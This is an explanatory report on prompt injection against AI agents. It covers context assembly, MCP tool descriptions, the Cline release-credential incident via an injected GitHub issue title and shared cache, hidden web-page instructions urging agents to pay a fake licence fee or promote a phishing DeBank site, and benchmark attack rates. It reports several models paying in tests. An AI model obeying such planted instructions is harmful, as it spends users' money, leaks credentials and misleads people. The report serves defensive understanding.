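# How prompt injection, altered tool descriptions and automatic prompt optimisation change what AI agents do

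## What tells an AI agent what to do

An AI agent is a language model with tools, which are software functions that let it send email, run code or make payments. It works through a task in several steps. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent. Operators control ordinary software with code that a machine executes exactly, but they steer an agent mostly with prose. At each step, the model receives a single sequence of text, called its context, and continues it with either an answer or a request to use a tool. Changing the context can therefore change what the same model does, and many people besides the operator can add text to it.

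The user's words are only a small part of what tells an AI agent what to do, as Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out about the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Much of the rest is text reused from session to session. The system prompt holds the operator's general instructions and comes before the user's request. Instruction files, such as project notes or a memory of earlier work, load at each session. Tool descriptions explain what each tool does, when to use it and what inputs it takes.

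### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, puts its context together. An office agent built the same way would handle a harmless request, to summarise today's email and book a meeting, roughly as follows.

Before the user's request arrives, the software around the model, called the harness, collects a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the operator's instructions. It then adds, in order, a note on the agent's permissions, any instruction files and a short description of the machine. The request goes last. Each item has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Codex gives the user's instruction files the user role, so they rank with the typed request, whoever wrote them.

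The model's first output is a request to call the mail tool. The harness makes the call, appends the day's messages to the text and sends it all back to the model. Suppose one message is from a colleague asking for a half-hour meeting on Thursday. The model outputs a request for the calendar, and the harness adds the week's entries to the text in the same way. The model then outputs a request to create a new entry with a time and a guest list. The turn ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool request.

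Each version of the text begins with the entire previous version, unchanged. Bolin explains that this saves computation. As a result, a stranger's email fetched at the first step is still in the context when the model fills in the guest list and when the user later makes another request. Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version only when the conversation grows too long.

| Text in the context | How it gets there | Who can write it |
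|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness or the model's provider inserts it | The operator and the provider |
| Tool descriptions | The mail and calendar services supply them | Whoever runs those services |
| Instruction files and memories | The harness loads them from storage | The user, the operator and often the agent |
| The request | The user types it | The user |
| Today's email | The mail tool returns it | Anyone who has the address |
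| Calendar entries | The calendar tool returns them | The user, colleagues and anyone who can send an invitation |

### The Model Context Protocol

Codex has some built-in tools, but the tools that users add usually come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools and receive their descriptions. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to need. A company sets up an MCP server for its mail system or database, and any agent with an MCP client can use it. The Model Context Protocol documentation compares this to a USB-C port.

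Within a year of its launch, the Model Context Protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), which announced the protocol's transfer to a fund under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

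The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines the description as human-readable text, but the harness passes it to the model, which relies on it to choose tools. The server's owner writes the description, and the list may change over time.

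Some of the specification's safeguards are recommendations, such as the one that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The specification does require clients to distrust a server's annotations (hints such as whether a tool only reads data) unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers wrote in March that most clients still treat installing a server as the sign that it is trusted. They also acknowledged that a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

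### Why instructions and data are hard to separate

In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples in which the language model GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside it instead. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web form. According to *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection". Prompt injection now covers any text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction.

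Early attackers typed their instructions into the model themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, document or email that somebody else's model retrieves. They made it work against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion software, and anticipated attacks on personal assistants that read mail, look up private data and send messages, much like the office agent above.

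Programmers can prevent SQL injection by giving the database its query and the user's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the designs of the time. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and stored values by different mechanisms, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden sentence asking for approval, a recruiter's screening model receives that sentence in the same stream of tokens as the recruiter's instructions.

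*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a comparable fault in older telephone networks. Control signals shared a line with voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel. Language models in general use have no such channel. Instead, they have role markers, which are special tokens that show where the user's turn or a tool's output begins.

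*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on those markers. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles and trained a simple classifier to predict each passage's role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text. The classifier's ratings depended on the style of the writing, and the markers made almost no difference.

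The same measure predicted which attacks on agents would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants) rose from 2% where the model confused roles least to 70% where it confused them most. In a related experiment, most models followed plain injections in no more than 2% of trials, and the weakest model did so in 26%. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised these rates to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learnt to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from. The models they attacked date from 2025, so the percentages may have changed since, but the explanation fits what David C describes.

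Developers have tried to train the missing distinction into the model, mainly with the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources by authority that OpenAI researchers proposed in April 2024. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first version had three levels, and its designers trained it into GPT-3.5 with artificial examples of conflicting instructions. Under such a ranking, a system prompt that forbids forwarding mail should override an email that asks the agent to forward it.

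The training helps. A model trained on the dataset in *IH-Challenge* (2026) scored 88.2% for robustness against people who adapted their attacks as they went, compared with 63.8% for GPT-5-Mini. Some attacks still work, though, and an attacker can usually try again. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models were brittle, and describes how a model can give a user's request more weight than the system prompt that should override it.

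*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ranking instructions in a hierarchy from separating instructions from data. A hierarchy settles which of two conflicting instructions prevails. Separation means deciding whether a piece of text is an instruction at all. An email that the user only wants summarised should not count as one, even when it conflicts with nothing. Rijo describes the limit of a hierarchy this way: "Ranking is a preference, not a partition." In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, still described prompt injection as unsolved (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

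### Three routes by which the text changes

Injected content is text that someone plants in material the agent will fetch while working on a task, such as an email or a web page. That person doesn't need access to the agent and often doesn't need to know who runs it.

An altered tool description comes from someone who controls the tool's server or has broken into it. The description is normally in the model's context before the user asks for anything, and it can influence requests unrelated to that tool. Claude Code holds back the full definitions of some tools until the model searches for them, which slightly reduces this exposure. A compromised tool can also do harm through its own code, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, treats it as two threats.

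The operator's staff, the user, or an intruder with the same access can rewrite an agent's standing instructions by changing its system prompt or an instruction file. Agents also make such changes. Claude Code used to rely on users to choose what went into its memory, but it now saves what seems relevant automatically. A prompt optimiser can also change a system prompt without a person writing the new text. It is a program that rewrites the prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score better.

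An instruction that reaches an agent by one route can later reach it by another. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injected instruction could persist across sessions if the model copied it into memory. It then becomes a standing instruction, and deleting the email it came from, for example, does not remove it.

Harmful changes can come through all three routes by mistake as well as by attack. A change is adversarial when someone makes it to turn the agent against its user or operator, and accidental when nobody intended the harm. Anthropic's staff found accidental conflicts in transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, where a single request could tell the model both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it needed extra reasoning to do so. An optimiser can cause a worse accident by finding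 wording that raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. The distinction matters for defence because checking who made an edit may stop an intruder but won't catch a colleague's careless mistake.

### Five questions to ask of each case

1. What text changed? An email and a system prompt reach the model at different points and with different rank, so the same sentence can have more effect in one than in the other.

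2. Who could change it? This group is usually much larger than the set of people who did. For the office agent's inbox it is anyone with the address.

3. Who reviewed it? Nobody approves incoming mail before the agent reads it. A tool may get one look, when the user installs it. A system prompt can have proper tests behind it: Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's for its newer models after finding no measurable loss on coding evaluations, though a test of coding ability would not necessarily catch a change in some other behaviour.

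4. How long did the change last? Fetched text normally goes when the conversation ends. A line in a memory file returns at every session until someone finds it, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can go on acting on a false premise long after its source has gone.

5. What was the agent able to do? An agent that can only write a summary will, at worst, write a bad one. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The office agent has all three, since it reads the user's mailbox, takes in messages from strangers and can send invitations. Removing one of them reduces the danger, but Fogel cautioned that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two.

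## A GitHub issue that exposed Cline's release credentials, February 2026

Cline is an open-source programming agent with about five million installs. Developers run it inside a code editor or as a command-line program downloaded from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On 17 February 2026, an outsider used one of the project's credentials to publish a version of the command-line program that also installed another agent, OpenClaw. The credential had probably leaked through a third agent that the project had set up in December to sort its bug reports.

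### An agent that took instructions from issue titles

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a change. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added an agent to analyse and answer issues. It used Anthropic's Claude and ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs on temporary machines. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) identifies two settings that together made the job dangerous. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and the agent had shell access, so it could run any command on the machine.

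The job also copied each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger's words appeared among the operator's own instructions, and nobody read them before the agent did. The office agent at least receives a stranger's email as the result of a tool call. The security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that he tried the attack on a copy of the project, and the agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction in every attempt.

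The agent's permissions appeared to let it do little damage. Its job could read Cline's code but not change it, and could write to issues. The only secret directly exposed to the job was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, however. GitHub Actions stores files from earlier runs, such as downloaded software libraries, so that later jobs start faster, and all jobs on a project's main branch can read and write the same store. Someone who could run code in the issue-sorting job could leave altered files in the cache. The nightly job would load them as if they were its own, and the attacker's code would then run in the job that held the publishing credentials. Keeping the release secrets out of the issue-sorting job should have limited the damage from an injection,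 as Willison (2026) observes in *6th March 2026*, but it didn't stop that job from altering files that the nightly job would load.

The nightly credentials also gave the same access as those for ordinary releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, so it works for everything that publisher offers there. On npm, the nightly and ordinary versions belonged to the same package. Khan concluded that anyone with a GitHub account could have sent software to millions of developers, many of whom had automatic updates on.

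### From the private report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. Neither replied. He sent a last email on 7 February and received a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

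Cline then had to replace every credential that might have leaked. It replaced those for the two extension shops, but for npm it deleted the wrong token (a string of characters that works like a password) and left the exposed one active. Staff checked their work on an npm management page, which listed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed token.

On 10 February, before the attack, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. He passed the warning to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all earlier tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. After the attack, Cline wrote to him again, saying that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

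At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. The release came from an ordinary user account and lacked the signed record of where it was built that Cline's automated pipeline had attached to earlier releases. It remained the current version for nearly eight hours, until Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m.

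### What prompt injection contributed

The attacker probably got in through prompt injection. Running code in a project's build system used to require contributing code, taking over a maintainer's account or finding a flaw in the build jobs. With this agent in place, an outsider could do it by writing a sentence in an issue title. Cline later described the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

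Everything after that depended on failures unrelated to language models, and fixing any one of them could have prevented the release.

Cline had not answered Khan's report when the earliest known attack on its own project took place on 28 January (UTC), almost four weeks after Khan's first message. If Cline had removed the agent in the meantime, the attacker would have had no agent to instruct. Without the shared cache, a successful injection would have given the attacker an Anthropic key and some control over issues, which is bad but would not have let them publish software.

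The token's long life mattered because the theft and the release were probably about two weeks apart. Cline had already adopted a safer method, called trusted publishing, in which each release gets a credential that soon expires. But according to *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), Cline had apparently never switched off the older method, although npm's documentation strongly recommends doing so. Cline's last chance to block the release came on 9 February, when it could still have done so by deleting the right token.

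The malicious title was up for only about five minutes before the account that wrote it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". By then the agent could already have acted on it, and changing the title would not revoke any token already stolen.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that a scanner for prompt injection won't detect a tampered cache, and that a guide to securing build systems won't cover attacks written in ordinary English. At Cline, one job was exposed to both problems, and it probably looked harmless to anyone who checked only its permissions.

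### How much harm it did

Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Automated systems also download npm packages and may account for some of these, so the count doesn't establish that 4,000 developer machines were compromised, as stated in *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a headline LWN carried from another site. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

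The program inside the package was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The attacker had changed only a settings file, raising the version number and adding an instruction to install OpenClaw. Cline called the payload "benign" and said that nobody had accessed user data. It checked everything it had published since 21 December and found no other unauthorised release. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low but notes that the installation was not authorised or intended.

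Several security specialists objected to that judgement. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but it is an agent that can run commands and read files and messages on its owner's computer. In CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026), Sarah Gooding of the security company Socket says it is "not a trivial package to have silently dropped onto a developer's machine". Socket classified the release as malware. David Shipley of Beauceron Security said the attackers had in effect turned OpenClaw itself into malware that security software would not stop.

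The danger of the installation depends on whether OpenClaw was running. Likhith describes a background service that survives restarts and gives an attacker a lasting foothold. But Plate found that the compromised release neither installed nor started that service, and Gooding agrees that nothing ran beyond the installation. An LWN reader added that OpenClaw can't do anything useful until someone gives it a key for a language model. Likhith's account therefore fits a machine where someone later set up OpenClaw, but there is no sign that the attacker did this anywhere. Snyk told users to replace any credentials on an affected machine, while Plate said there was no need.

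Cline is right that nobody has shown any damage beyond the unwanted installation. But its critics are also right that "benign" describes the software better than the act of installing it without permission, since thousands of downloads carried an agent with wide access that the recipients had not chosen and might not notice. The attacker could just as easily have sent a program that steals passwords, as SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out, so the damage was low because of what the attacker chose to send, not because of Cline's defences.

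### Who did it

Nobody has publicly identified the person who published the release. The fullest investigation is *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's disclosure. The break-in seems to have happened before the disclosure, and so not to have been caused by it. Snyk dated the attack to eight days after the disclosure, but that is the date of the release.

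The issue closely resembled tests that Khan had run on his copy of the project. He confirmed to Bargury that the copy had been public until recently, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the flaw by watching Khan's activity. If so, Khan's public copy revealed the method while his report was still unread. Khan denies that the account was his, and says in a statement in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. The investigation log, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), shows that Khan and the unknown account used different addresses to receive test signals. This supports his denial, though one person could have used both addresses.

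The day before, the same account had tried a different attack on a test project owned by the software company New Relic. Bargury says New Relic had set up the project for people who look for security flaws in return for rewards, and infers that the attacker was one of them and was giving a demonstration. Plate thought the release had "more the character of a prank". Both explanations are guesses, though they fit the payload.

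The link between the account and the release is also circumstantial. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised as typical of a cache-tampering tool he had published. He could not tell who had used it or whether they had got in through the issue-sorting agent, though he considered that the most obvious route. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Whoever stole it may have published the release or passed the token to someone else.

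### Cline's repairs

Removing the agent closed this way in completely, but it also ended the service the agent provided. Cline promised to limit any future automation of this kind to read-only work with no shell.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar restriction in real GitHub jobs where agents reviewed code sent in by outsiders. All nine attacks it tried worked when there was no defence. Restricting the agents' tools stopped every attempt to steal credentials through the shell, but five attacks still succeeded. Four distorted the agent's judgement, for example by persuading it to overlook a security flaw, and one ran up the operator's bill. The restriction also interfered with one of the five legitimate tasks, which needed a shell. An issue-sorting agent without a shell could presumably still be persuaded to dismiss a serious bug report, but that is a much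 smaller problem than losing the release credentials.

Removing the agent's shell access can also fail to prevent an attack if an ordinary script acts on what the agent writes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example adapted from OpenAI's Codex project, in which an agent chose labels for an issue and a later step applied them. Anyone who can influence the agent's answer can then influence what the script does. Cline's rule will work best if it covers these later steps as well as the agent's tools.

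The changes to publishing deal more directly with what went wrong in February. Cline stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials. It already had trusted publishing, which uses such credentials, before the attack, so the improvement is that it no longer allows publishing with long-lived ones. A stolen credential that soon expires is of little use two weeks later. Short-lived credentials would not stop someone who was already running code inside the release job, so this repair depends on keeping the cache out of that job. Khan had also recommended separate publishing identities for nightly and ordinary releases. Cline did not list that among its repairs, but said it was reviewing all its automation credentials.

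Cline's staff must now test that a revoked credential has stopped working, which addresses the mistake of 9 February. Cline was still preparing a formal process for answering security reports when it published its account. That process may be the most valuable fix, because a quick reply in January would have made the others less urgent.

Other projects have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 automated jobs on GitHub that use AI and confirmed 496 flaws that an outsider could exploit, 343 of them previously unknown. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI components they analysed, only 21 had explicit controls on who could start them. Cline had used one of these 21 and set it to let anyone start it. The researchers reported 187 of the previously unknown flaws first and had received 26 replies by the time they wrote their paper.

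## Hidden text on web pages aimed at browsing and paying agents

Whoever attacked Cline targeted one project's agent. An attacker can also put instructions on a web page and wait for agents to find them. Anyone can publish a page, and no one has to approve it before an agent reads it. Some browsing agents can spend their users' money, so a thief could profit if one of them followed the instructions.

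People usually can't see these instructions, but a model can still receive them. In a small test, Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to an ordinary visitor. Four of the six reached the model as normal page text, because the software that fetched the page took the words from its source code and ignored the styling rules, which can hide a paragraph or make text white on a white background. The software left out only the instructions in a code comment and an image description. Visitors would have seen that the service cost £52 a year, but a few lines later the model also received a request to say it was free.

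Even after hidden text reaches the model, the attack works only if the model follows the text and the agent has a tool that can do what the attacker wants.

### The two campaigns

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two groups of sites that tried to do this, and the press covered it in early July 2026. In both campaigns, the attackers filled their pages with search keywords to make agents more likely to find them, and hid instructions for AI models in the source code.

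The first campaign was a payment scam. One site posed as the documentation for a Python programming library. An agent trying to fix a program might search for the library, open the site and read that the error came from a missing licence. The hidden text directed the agent to buy a developer licence for $3, either by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated and displayed a fake licence key so that the purchase would appear to have worked.

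The attacker had put the instruction in the page twice, once in a paragraph positioned far off the screen and once in a block of the structured data that websites provide to help search engines interpret them. Zscaler suggests that agents may give such data more weight than ordinary text, though it says this varies between agents. Having two copies also helps the attacker if an agent's software discards one.

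The request was well chosen because programmers do pay for keys, and an agent that has to get a program working could reasonably see a $3 licence as part of the job. An instruction hierarchy might not help much, since nothing in the request obviously conflicts with what the user asked for.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. Their names suggest tools for jobs that people might well give an agent, such as booking restaurants and applying for visas. According to SC Media, the other sites also had requests for small payments, such as to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis.

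In the second campaign, an attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. The page, which did not ask for money, contained hidden text telling models to ignore their earlier instructions, treat the fake address as official and rank it first when users asked how to log in or whether DeBank was safe. The text also told models not to mention the word in the address that might have revealed that the site was fake.

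An agent that treated this as true could send its user to the fake site. Zscaler also warns that the false claim could be added to documents the agent consults for later answers, and remain there after the website is gone.

### Whether any agent paid

Zscaler does not report a single victim. The only agents it saw pay were its own.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and making payments, and ran it in an isolated environment with no real money. It set no spending limit, to measure the most damage the scam could do. In the system prompt, it told the agent to work independently and decide which tools to use. Zscaler tried 26 language models in this agent, and four of them made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The first three were at least a year old by then. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model,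 so a model that refused might have paid on another run.

The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested. Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. Even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent sent it, because the site showed the same payment options to human visitors.

Some secondary accounts went further than this evidence. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes a summary, marked as AI-generated, which states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. SecurityWeek's headline, *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*, could easily give readers the same impression. Zscaler added to the confusion by describing its laboratory results as "measurable real-world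 impact". It documented a real attempt at fraud and a test in which that attempt would have worked on some models. Its report contains no evidence that anyone lost money, although a $3 loss may have gone unnoticed.

The test of the fake DeBank site had a milder result, which depended heavily on what else the models could see. When Zscaler supplied the official site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared alongside other sources but without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page shown. An agent searching for a well-known service would probably find the real site too, so the test that included the official site may be the most realistic.

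A spending limit might not have stopped the agents in the first test, since many operators would set one well above $3. Requiring the user to approve every payment would have given them a chance to ask why a library that looked free needed a licence.

### How much planted text there is

Two campaigns can't show how common the practice is. Google tried to measure this by scanning the public web, and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly from static English-language sites. The archive includes blogs and forums but leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling.

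Google's researchers first searched for phrases that often appear in injections, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the pages they found were harmless, and many were articles and research papers about prompt injection. So the researchers had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding document. People then reviewed the results. Google acknowledges that the method could miss an attack with unusual wording.

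Much of the rest was not criminal. Some site owners hid jokes that would make an assistant change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, or assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Several tried to keep agents away, and one directed them to a page that would load text forever.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some instructions to delete all the files on a user's machine. It thought the deletion attempts would probably not work. Most seemed to come from individuals experimenting or playing pranks, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques security researchers published in 2025.

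The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of malicious pages at either date, so the increase could be from a very low base. The figure also measures only how much text was planted, so it doesn't show whether agents obeyed the instructions.

Other reports suggest more organisation than Google saw. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of shared tools. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. Zscaler's ten linked repositories fit that description better than Google's picture of lone pranksters. Google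 expected attacks to increase in number and quality, because agents are becoming more useful targets and attackers can use agents to cut their costs.

### How often injection works on current models

The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures describe a model one version behind its latest.

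The security company Gray Swan developed a benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack agents, and for the benchmark it selected 1,804 attacks that worked on many different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are designed to make the agent cause serious harm, such as by leaking private data or making an unintended payment. They don't adapt to the model being tested.

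Fable 5.1 followed an injection in 0.1% of single attempts. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. The figures for its predecessor, Fable 5, were 0.6% and 6.5%. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic left out of those comparisons any models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because attackers tailor their entries to the model they are attacking and such models then do worse on the benchmark. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the scores measure how models handle attacks written for other models. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without their special injection filters, while other companies' public services may have had filters running.

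Anthropic's other tests gave attackers more help. For coding, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. Shade had already trained on the 40 test scenarios, though against earlier Claude models, and it then had 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 and the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

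| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, first version | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Shade, stronger version | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Shade, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
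| Browsing | Fixed attacks, developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The browsing test is the closest to the situation Zscaler described. It recorded no failures, which is encouraging, but it covered 110 scenarios and used attacks that people had developed against an older model. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, seeing no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios.

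The high coding figures reflect Fable 5.1 less than they appear to, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered many of the requests. Anthropic runs a separate filter to stop people misusing Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, and when the filter reacts, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections, though these may have been easier cases, since the filter had let them through. The combined figure is still the relevant one for users because it measures how the whole product behaves. The cyberattack filter made the product more exposed to prompt injection, and Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

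Newer and larger models were not always safer. Against the stronger attacker and without injection filters, Claude Opus 5 failed in 90.93% of attempts, compared with 19.47% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile instruction comes in the conversation itself, and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads web pages, and it means a failure rate of 2.87%, about 290 times the rate for direct attacks. These results don't support ranking GPT-6 Sol against Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different tests and Anthropic's own results range from 0.07% to 56.87% depending on the setting and the attacker.

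*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has breached. Security vendors have a commercial interest in finding such failures, just as developers have an interest in low attack success rates, but one verified success is enough to show that a model can fail.

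### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

An agent with a failure rate of 1% is still at risk, because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 14% after 15 attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200.

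Reducing p, the chance that each attempt works, still helps a great deal. An attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success when p is 1%, and about 690 when it is 0.1%. A defence that cuts p to a tenth therefore forces the attacker to make roughly ten times as many attempts, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can make that many.

Real attempts aren't independent, as Anthropic's results show. With filters on, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts. If every attempt had had that same chance, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of them, but Shade did so in only 18. In the computer-use test, Claude Opus 5 followed five injections out of 2,800, and all five were in the same scenario.

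The successes cluster because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If an attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never works on the rest, its average success rate is 1%. But somebody who tries it a hundred times on one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that the formula would give.

But an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so p rises as the attempts go on. Extra training raised Shade's success rate on the same 40 coding scenarios from 9.26% to 56.87%. Repetition can also end an attack early, because an operator may notice the failed attempts and block the attacker.

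Anthropic says it deliberately made its coding test generous to the attacker. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking and can't try 200 times without risking detection. That is reasonable for a private company's internal agent. It is less reassuring for a popular product that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise on their own copy, where the eventual victim won't see the failed attempts. Khan similarly tested the Cline attack on a copy of the project.

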